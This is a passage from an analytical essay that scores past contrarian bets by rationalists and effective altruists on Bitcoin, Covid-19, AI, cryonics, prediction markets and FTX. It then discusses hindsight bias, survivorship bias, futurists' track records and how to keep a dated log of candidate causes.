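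## How rationalist and effective altruist contrarian bets turned out

Rationalists and effective altruists sometimes cite their past record as a reason to trust them about AI. They say they noticed Bitcoin, Covid-19 and AI itself before most people did. Spotting Bitcoin or Covid-19 early gave people a chance to make money or avoid illness. That isn't the same as finding a neglected cause, but it takes some of the same skills.

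To score such a bet fairly, you need to know what people claimed, when they claimed it, how unusual the claim was at the time, whether anyone acted on it, and what happened. Leaving out any of these can change the result. For example, people who warned of a pandemic in mid-March 2020 were right, but nearly everyone was saying the same by then. Someone who correctly thought Bitcoin was cheap in 2011 but didn't buy any made no money from the prediction.

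The table scores seven well-known bets in this way. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Bet | Claim and date | How unusual then | Who acted | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a major technology | By 2015: AI could transform society | Unusual, except at a few AI companies | Some people changed careers | Right |
| AI as a catastrophic risk | Early 2000s: misaligned AI could kill everyone | Very unusual | Donors and new organisations | Open |
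| Covid-19 | Late February 2020: prepare now | Not very unusual | Some people prepared | Right, but not early |
| Cryptocurrency | 2011: a tiny chance of a huge rise makes Bitcoin worth buying | Very unusual | A small minority | Right |
| Cryonics | 2000s: a small chance of revival is worth paying for | Very unusual | Few | Open |
| Prediction markets | By 1995: betting on ideas would improve thinking | Very unusual | Researchers and start-ups | Partly right |
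| Trust in FTX | By 2022: the exchange's founders were a sound source of money | Not unusual | Charities that relied on their grants | Wrong |

### Cryonics, prediction markets and FTX

Cryonics means freezing people soon after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person, but most LessWrong users gave it less than a 10% chance of working, according to Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). Supporters claim only that a small chance of living indefinitely is worth the price. This makes the bet hard to judge, because one revival would vindicate it, while decades without one would count against it only slightly.

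In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use these markets to speed up human thought, and The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) presented this as one of several disorienting ideas. The markets have since become a large business, and people traded more than $3 billion on Polymarket on the 2024 American presidential election. But much of the trading elsewhere is on sport, and a 2025 article listed in Gwern's *'forecasting' directory* reports five new lawsuits over sports markets against Kalshi, Robinhood and other firms. Few governments or companies use the prices to make decisions, so Hanson's main hope remains largely untested.

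Trusting FTX was the worst failure of the seven. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who said he was making money to give it away, and prominent members of the movement advised him on his giving. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Large investors such as BlackRock had also trusted him, so trusting him was hardly contrarian. But some effective altruists knew him much better than the investors did. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years before the collapse.

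### Covid-19

Some rationalists believe that LessWrong users recognised the danger of Covid-19 unusually early. In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, Yarrow Bouchard compared the dates of their posts with those of public events and concluded that this belief was a myth.

| Date in 2020 | Elsewhere | On LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| January | Shops in several North American cities sell out of masks; 37% of Americans say they are very concerned about the virus spreading there | Little or nothing |
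| By 5 February | *The New York Times* reports that many leading experts now expect a pandemic | Two posts, the first cautious and recommending vitamins |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tells Americans to prepare for severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency | Users discuss when to cancel a workshop, and the top answer relies on CDC guidance |
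| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine | |
| 28 February | The S&P 500 share index has already fallen sharply | The most prominent post telling readers to prepare |
| Early March | American states declare emergencies and shoppers empty the shelves | The number of posts rises steeply |

The main warning on LessWrong therefore came three days after the CDC's. Its author had posted it on his own blog a day earlier, and a note in the text suggests that he wrote it the day before that, which was still a day after the CDC's warning. Bouchard found it odd that the author congratulated his readers on being ahead. The audit has at least one mistake (Washington, not Ohio, declared an emergency on 29 February), but this doesn't affect the comparison.

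Someone replied that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, credits rationalists with persuading him that the government had to change its policy. Bouchard doubts that Cummings is a reliable witness and can't tell what the bloggers persuaded him to do, or when. In mid-March, two weeks after the LessWrong post, scientists were still publishing open letters demanding stricter measures, and the national lockdown began only on 23 March. Another reader pointed out that Kim Kardashian's access to Donald Trump allowed her to persuade him to free a prisoner but didn't make her a leading thinker on criminal justice.

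If Cummings is right, the bloggers did something useful by getting a warning through to a powerful man who had missed or ignored it elsewhere. That doesn't make them early, but it suggests that people who repeat a warning in the right place can matter as much as those who give it first.

Other readers offered examples from outside LessWrong's main posts. One, relying on rationalist sources, had told their parents to wear masks at the airport when the American government was advising against it. Another had heard of rationalists who foresaw a lockdown and chose whom to spend it with. Bouchard searched only public posts, so the audit would have missed private decisions like these. But the readers were recalling them years later, and officials may have played down masks to protect hospital supplies, in which case it was not very hard to give better advice than they did.

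A third example was microCOVID, a website that rationalists built to estimate the risk of everyday activities. It was useful, but it went public in August 2020, and other groups had released similar calculators by mid-May. Gregory Lewis, the doctor who recommends deferring to experts, harshly criticised the effective altruists' response in an April 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Bouchard mostly compares LessWrong users with whichever newspaper, agency or market reacted first. A group could be slower than all of those and still be ahead of most people, though the full shopping trolleys suggest that LessWrong users were not far ahead of the public either. A better comparison would be with people of similar age and education who had never read LessWrong, and Bouchard suggests computer-science students at Berkeley. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, so for now Covid-19 is poor evidence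 that rationalists see dangers early.

### Noticing Bitcoin and buying it

The record on cryptocurrency is much stronger. LessWrong users first discussed Bitcoin in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. Gwern wrote that a coin could someday be worth more than $10,000, and the price passed that level in 2017.

As Yudkowsky later summarised the argument, Bitcoin had about a 0.5% chance of reaching $5,000, which made a coin worth 0.005 × $5,000 = $25 on average. Gwern concluded that it was worth mining bitcoins, which means using a computer to do calculations for the network in return for new coins. In an exchange preserved in Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011), Dai responded to the $25 figure by pointing out that anyone who believed it could simply buy the coins.

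Few LessWrong readers had profited from cryptocurrency by December 2017, according to Alexander's survey of his blog's readers. Among those who had come from LessWrong, 15% had made at least $1,000 and 3% had made over $100,000. Among all his readers, 9% had made at least $1,000. These figures are probably much higher than for the general public, but a comparison with other programmers would be fairer.

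Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the early posts about Bitcoin, looked up how to buy it, found pages of technical instructions and given up. In 2016 he advised his father to buy Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and his father made a hundred times his money. Alexander never bought any Ethereum himself. He concluded that LessWrong users had become better at forming beliefs than at acting on them.

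He also thought the episode showed that arguments based on a tiny chance of an enormous gain sometimes work, as hits-based giving assumes. Gwern was right about the price but wrong about the reason, since he had imagined Bitcoin reaching $10,000 by becoming a world currency.

Yudkowsky argued that there was nothing to regret. Thousands of professional investors wanted to get rich, and almost all of them stayed out of Bitcoin too. He asked what general rule would have led someone to buy it in 2011 without also buying many worthless things. A person who backed every supposed 5,000-fold opportunity might have lost money on three or four and given up before Bitcoin came along.

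The arithmetic partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, which is a better defence of people who never looked into Bitcoin than of people who agreed it was a good bet and did nothing. If each opportunity of this kind has a 0.5% chance of paying 5,000 times the stake, buying all of them returns 25 times the money on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, buying all of them loses half the money on average. Nobody in 2011 could reliably tell which chance was closer to the truth, but each bet would have cost only a few dollars, so even someone who thought the lower figure more likely had reason to buy a few coins.

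Bitcoin may also have stayed cheap because it was hard to buy. In 2011 buyers had to send money through obscure payment companies, and one LessWrong user suspected that the price would have risen sooner if buying had been easy. Causes may likewise stay neglected because they are hard to act on, and even fewer people will take the trouble because they can't expect to get rich from it.

Rationalist organisations still benefited from cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky said that cryptocurrency donations provided about half the 2017 funding of his institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexander, in *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, thanked Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb for supporting several of the community's organisations. But a donor's wealth is weak evidence of the recipients' foresight. One LessWrong user believed that Buterin was interested in cryptocurrency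 before he discovered the rationalists. The same user said that the institute sold a gift of another cryptocurrency for $500,000 in 2014, and that the gift would later have been worth $50 million.

### The Extropians' forecasts

Many of these ideas go back to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who met mainly through an email list in the 1990s. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler took part. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) introduced the Extropians to British readers as a Californian cult whose members hoped to live forever and wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

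Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, read through the Extropians list's archive and was constantly surprised by how much of the present discussion of AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. He also reviewed 1995 forecasts by Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others of when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would eat asteroids. More than thirty years later, neither is close. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, cites Tabarrok's work for an example of speculation going badly wrong, though his essay mostly defends people who speculate.

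The group also expected nanotechnology too soon. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler was giving a rough date of 2013, and Yudkowsky's own guess was earlier.

A co-founder of the Extropy Institute defended its record in a comment published by Roots of Progress. He said that from the early 1990s people on its email list discussed many ideas that now seem prophetic, and that Hal Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, but nobody has established who invented the currency. According to Bitcoin Archive, Dai, another suspected inventor, said that he had only described a similar idea, in 1998, and that Bitcoin's inventor had thought of it independently.

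The Extropians discussed AI risk, digital money and prediction markets very early. According to The Observer, they also published articles on time travel and wormholes, which are easy to forget when listing their successes. A reader of their magazine in 1995 would have found several subjects that became important over the next thirty years, but would have had little idea which ones they were and would have been badly misled about the timing.

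### What Matthews took back

Matthews, a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and farmed animals, but most people there wanted to talk about AI. He then wrote in Vox that he worried the movement was abandoning the world's poorest people for a technology that didn't exist.

He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. Three people he met there later did influential work. Chris Olah helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research.

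Matthews blames two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but not an AI that could outsmart people. He now has much more trust in the community that took AI seriously, and points to its recent forecasts. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

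Matthews has a professional interest in this conclusion because he works for Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on AI safety. He discloses this, and the evidence that AI has become important doesn't depend on where he works. His choice of people is a bigger weakness. He admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015, and he would naturally remember those who became famous. Also, Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working full-time on AI safety.

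He says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would change society, not to reject any particular estimate of its dangers. He is still sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year. Someone could accept his whole retraction and still think AI is unlikely to kill anyone.

Someone can be right that AI will matter and still be wrong about when or how it will arrive. Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing at first. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

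He also seems to have been wrong about much of the mechanism. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement who would discover some deep insights and, without much computing power, write an AI that improved its own code. When Hanson pressed him, he said it was at least plausible that economic output could then rise by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of both, although Hanson didn't foresee today's methods either. The idea that AI would help improve itself has held up better, since companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

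No one yet knows whether AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes. He recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he thought it was close to certain. Neither Matthews's retraction nor the growth of the AI industry shows which estimate was more accurate, or whether both were far too high.

### Garfinkel and Ngo on trusting pioneers

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, collected these and other examples to argue that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who have thought about AI risk for a long time. He thinks Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

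He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had used the ones that first came to mind. He had meant them to represent the main belief behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but realised he couldn't defend that claim. After reading the comments, he also said he might drop one of the six. The examples therefore show that Yudkowsky has made some large mistakes, but not how often he makes them.

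In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel added that being first can be a reason for caution. Overconfident people reach conclusions before the evidence supports them, so they will often be early when they happen to be right. They may also grow attached to the idea. Sceptics who were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds. He still thought that pioneers usually deserve somewhat more trust, but that a poor record could outweigh this.

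Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the post was unfair. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thought most people with cleaner records have never made a bold claim. He also argued that hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how many foolish things other people would have said if they had tried to invent the arguments for AI risk. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought the main reason to listen to such people is to learn which ideas deserve attention.

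Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original. But he replied that the community already took AI risk seriously, so it needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

They also disagreed about how much such numbers affect decisions. Ngo imagined a project that will succeed only if some of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and then gives him 30% of the weight, gets

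0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The project looks about twice as good as it would to a funder who treated him like anyone else. Ngo thought this difference was small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI research.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that the differences can be far larger when a funder chooses between causes. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If there is a 50% chance that AI will, the work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, an estimate Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, the work is worth 5,000 times less than at 50%.

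Ngo answered that funders should divide their money among several coherent views of the world and spend each share on whatever is best according to that view, rather than plug one person's probabilities into such a calculation. If Yudkowsky's view gets 20% of the money, biosecurity can still receive plenty from the rest. This protects a funder from one person's extreme estimate, but somebody still has to choose the shares. Shah pointed out that cutting a view's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

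Ngo and Garfinkel could both be right, because a group can be good at suggesting causes and bad at estimating how likely each is to be important. As an invented example, suppose a group proposes 20 unusual causes and gives each a 60% chance of being important, but only four are. An ordinary panel of experts proposes another 20, of which one is important. A funder looking for ideas should start with the group's list, which has four times as many good ones. But a funder who believed the 60% estimate would expect 12 successes and could easily spend three times as much as the list justified.

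The Extropians and Yudkowsky's early work fit this description fairly well, but not everyone in these communities does. Most LessWrong users, for example, were far from confident about cryonics. Matthews also praises the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, which were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

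A funder could therefore take candidate priorities from the original thinkers and probabilities from forecasters with scored track records. This should work well for questions that will be answered within a year or two, such as how fast AI companies will grow. It helps much less with whether a superintelligent AI would turn on people, because no forecaster has a track record on anything like it.

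## Correcting for hindsight and survivorship when scoring the heuristics

A funder can check a forecaster against dated predictions, but hardly anyone has kept such a record for the search heuristics. People usually judge the heuristics by looking back at causes that are now well known and asking which heuristic would have found them. This tends to make the heuristics look better than they are, because the people judging know how things turned out and see only the causes that succeeded.

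### Knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In his first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of these outcomes had happened.

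Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

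The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after severe setbacks. Someone who now rereads the early arguments about AI may likewise notice the sentences that turned out to matter and overlook the rest.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students how an event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In a third, students who had been told the outcome guessed how people who hadn't been told had answered, and were off by 8.7 points.

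Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

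Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) found hindsight bias again with 890 people, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not. Many experiments with other materials have also found the bias, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

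In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If the same applied to AI, someone who now thinks that in 2000 they would have given it a 50% chance of becoming important would really have given it about 33%. The right correction could easily be larger or smaller, because the students spent half an hour at most on an obscure war, while people have been hearing about AI for years.

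*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people can become overconfident about a future full of surprises when the past seems unsurprising. Someone looking for neglected causes who thinks the importance of AI was obvious in 2000 may expect the next important cause to be obvious too, and reject a candidate that looks as odd as AI did then.

### Seeing only the successes

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions only from successes because the failures have dropped out of sight. Suppose two heuristics have each produced five hits, one from 20 candidates (a hit rate of 25%) and the other from 500 (1%). They look equally good on a list of successes. But if examining a candidate costs $10,000, the first heuristic costs $40,000 per hit and the second costs $1 million.

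The second could still be the better choice if its hits were typically more than 25 times as valuable as the first's. The size of the hits therefore matters as well as the hit rate, especially to a funder looking for a few enormous successes.

Twenty candidates is also a small sample. With five hits from 20, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run hit rate is about 9% to 49%. With five from 500, it is 0.3% to 2.3%. These two heuristics clearly differ, but a scorer would need about 100 candidates from each heuristic to reliably distinguish one with a 25% hit rate from one with a 10% hit rate.

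Vaughan worked only from successes, so his list can't show a hit rate. One reader of *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X* pointed out that if some other heuristic were better at finding hidden causes, nobody would know, because nobody had tried it. Vaughan's three might also have already turned up most of what they can. The reader suggested compiling a list of heuristics that people had tried without success. Another reader thought it would be more useful to develop new methods than to extend the existing ones.

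A list of failed heuristics would be a good start, but it can't show what an untried one would find. To learn that, someone has to deliberately use unfamiliar heuristics for long enough to produce a fair number of candidate priorities, and record the poor candidates.

### Other ways to miscount

People often credit a technique with finding a cause when they used it only afterwards to justify that cause. Vaughan credited AI safety to watching coming technologies, but Yudkowsky, one of its pioneers, came to it by changing his mind about his own plan to build a superintelligent AI. Supporters of crucial considerations and supporters of inverting assumptions could both claim this as a success. Giving all three techniques full credit would count one cause as three successes.

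Farmed animals are another example. People were campaigning for animals decades before Lecky described the widening moral circle, so they can't have first thought of the cause by extending his trend. To credit a technique fairly, a scorer needs a dated document showing somebody using it before they had identified the candidate.

Counting funding as proof can also make the scoring circular, because a technique can score well just because the funder likes it. Suppose a funder who likes scenarios pays for 10 of the 20 candidates that scenario writers suggest and none of the 20 that come from comparing disciplines. If every funded candidate counts as a hit, scenarios score 50% and comparing disciplines scores 0%, even if all 40 candidates are equally good.

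Judging unresolved candidates too soon is also a mistake. Suppose a heuristic has produced 5 hits, 9 dead ends and 6 candidates that are still open. Its hit rate is 25% if the open ones all fail and 55% if they all succeed. Leaving them out gives 36%, but that figure is misleading if hits and failures take different lengths of time to resolve. For example, a warning of a pandemic can come true within months, while a warning that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't be proved wrong until then.

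Critics can also be too quick to call a warning false. In a 2013 European Environment Agency study, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which governments had supposedly regulated something that turned out to be harmless. They judged only four to fit this description: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, were still in dispute, or had never led to regulation.

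The 4 false warnings among the 88 cases don't show how often warnings in general are false, because the 88 were cases that somebody had complained about, not a sample of all warnings. A warning can also be false even if no government acts on it. The agency's report argues for taking early warnings more seriously, so readers may want a second opinion on the disputed cases.

A warning that helps prevent a problem can later look false. Before 2000, companies and governments spent enormous sums fixing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how many the repairs prevented. A scorer needs a comparison, such as similar systems that nobody repaired, before counting this kind of warning as a hit or a miss.

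### What complete samples show

One way to avoid survivorship bias is to collect every forecast from a set of documents, including the forgotten ones. Carie Mullins and her team did this for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). They extracted 769 forecasts of events at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 769 forecasts, 761 were clear enough to assess, and the team could establish what had happened for 435 of them. It then excluded 12 failures with extremely large errors and analysed the remaining 423.

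In all, 152 forecasts succeeded, which is 36% of those analysed. If every forecast that the team couldn't check had failed, the success rate across all 761 would be 20%, and if every one had succeeded, it would be 63%.

| Method | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 38 | 40 | 49% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Models | 41 | 66 | 38% |
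| Games and scenarios | 40 | 88 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 48 | 17% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every method did better than guessing. Her test doesn't support this, because it could only have shown that a method did worse. Expert opinion scored below 21%, but not by enough to rule out chance. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the low score may reflect that study rather than expert opinion in general.

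Forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as forecasts of 10 years, but they had a wider margin of error. A 30-year forecast counted as a success if it was up to nine years early or late, while a 10-year forecast could miss by only three.

Some forecasts were much easier than others. One was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Another, made in 1964, was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. A searcher could get a high hit rate from forecasts like these without finding anything neglected.

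The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues ran a closer test of searching for neglected problems. In 2009 they picked 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect the world's wildlife and plants, and ten years later they reviewed all 15. Five, including microplastics and laboratory-grown meat, seemed to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

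Eleven out of 15 is impressive, particularly because the group published the whole list in advance. But the researchers were judging their own choices, and they relied partly on how much attention scientists and the news media had given each issue. Attention is easier to measure than harm, and a well-known list may itself draw attention to the issues on it. It would also help to know what happened to the issues the group considered and rejected. If half of those became important too, the selection added less than it seems.

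### Why graders disagree about futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know how well people had predicted technology decades ahead, without selecting people famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb Research, a small consultancy, then collected predictions from about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column below shows the rates recalculated with every ambiguous result and near miss counted as wrong.

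| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on a phone's screen, but he also thought that cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. On difficult predictions, Clarke had 14 right and 10 wrong, while Heinlein had 1 right and 16 wrong.

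Other graders have been much harsher on futurists. One sceptic graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and judged that none of those who could be scored had got more than about 10% of their predictions right. Michio Kaku got 3%. Ray Kurzweil got 7% (4 predictions out of 59), though a business partner of his had claimed 86% for him.

How near misses were graded explains only part of the gap, since even the strict rates in the table are between 28% and 40%. The sceptic also judged different people, several of whom expected almost every trend in technology to accelerate. And he refused to grade predictions that no outcome could contradict. Arb's graders marked one such prediction as right, a passage saying that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Because of the "may well", the passage would not have been wrong even if this had never happened.

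Readers of the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay (2022) raised further disagreements about how to score predictions. The graders had credited Heinlein with predicting that one giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, apparently because planes have autopilots. After a reader objected, the person who collected the data changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. Two other readers disagreed about a set of French illustrations from 1899 showing life in 2000. One thought the vast majority were comically bad, and the other thought more than half were accurate if you judged the machines by what they did instead of how they looked.

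Another reader suspected that choosing the Big Three favoured good predictors, because science fiction that looks ridiculous a few decades later is less likely to become a classic. Karnofsky reduced this problem by using only non-fiction, but writers who imagine the future well in stories may also do so in essays.

The difficulty ratings have a weakness too, because the graders made them after the outcomes were known. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. The graders later lowered its difficulty to 3 out of 5, and Karnofsky disagreed. Fischhoff's results suggest that correct predictions will look easier in hindsight than they did at the time.

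Reviewers can disagree even about the same book. A 2002 paper judged that about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) were accurate, while Mullins counted 12 successes out of 32, or 38%. Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90–95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky thinks it matters more that nearly half of such interesting predictions were right.

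Both can be right, since suggesting good possibilities and judging their chances are separate skills, as the dispute over Yudkowsky's record also showed. Karnofsky used the record to argue that people should take predictions about advanced AI seriously, and a mediocre record may be enough for that. None of these studies shows how often futurists identify a problem that is also neglected and solvable.

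### Keeping a candidate log

A searcher can avoid most of these errors by recording every candidate, including those that seem unpromising, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Bouchard used dated posts to check what LessWrong users had said about Covid-19, but people don't post about every idea they reject.

Each entry needs the date, the technique that produced the candidate, the probability that it will be a hit, and a result that would make the searcher drop it. The entry should also define a hit without mentioning funding. The table shows one entry, with invented dates, probabilities and tests.

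| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 October 2026 |
| Candidate | Tools to check whether a country is secretly training large AI models |
| Technique | Scenario writing: a story about two governments pausing AI needed tools that did not exist |
| Evidence for the technique | Dated drafts from before and after the writer noticed the gap |
| Earlier work | Technical proposals since 2023 |
| Hit if | By the end of 2031, independent experts find that the tools can detect a hidden training run and that governments negotiating limits on AI need them |
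| Searcher's probability | 25% |
| Median probability from five outsiders | 10% |
| Drop if | By the end of 2028, testers have hidden a large training run from the best tools in three trials out of three |
| Judges | Two people who did not propose the candidate and do not work for its funder |
| Status | Open; first review on 1 October 2028 |

The outsiders' estimate records how unusual the idea was at the time, so nobody has to reconstruct this later. The test for dropping the idea stops the searcher from explaining away every bad result. If somebody invents a much better tool in 2030, they can log it as a new candidate with a new date, but the old entry still counts as a miss.

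The judges should see the candidates without the techniques or probabilities attached. It would also help to mix in some that the searcher did not choose, such as entries drawn at random from Sempere's list. If the judges mark 20% of the searcher's candidates as hits and 18% of the random ones, the technique is barely better than picking at random.

To score the probabilities, subtract each one from the outcome (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss), square the differences and take the average. Lower is better. For example, suppose 5 of 20 candidates are hits. Someone who gave each a 25% chance scores

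(5 × 0.75² + 15 × 0.25²) / 20 = 0.19

while someone who gave each a 60% chance scores 0.31. A searcher can have a low hit rate and still score well by being honest about it.

The log should record important problems the searcher missed as well as candidates that failed. Every few years, people who haven't seen the log could list the problems that have turned out to matter most. If 3 of the 10 they name appear in the log, the searcher found 30%. Without this check, a searcher could score perfectly by logging one safe candidate a decade.

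People who know that others are scoring them may stop logging strange ideas. A funder can reduce this pressure by rewarding complete records and giving more credit for hits that outsiders thought unlikely. Someone also has to maintain the log until the results are known. Sempere abandoned his ratings within about two years, so this should probably be someone other than the searcher, with money set aside for the later reviews.
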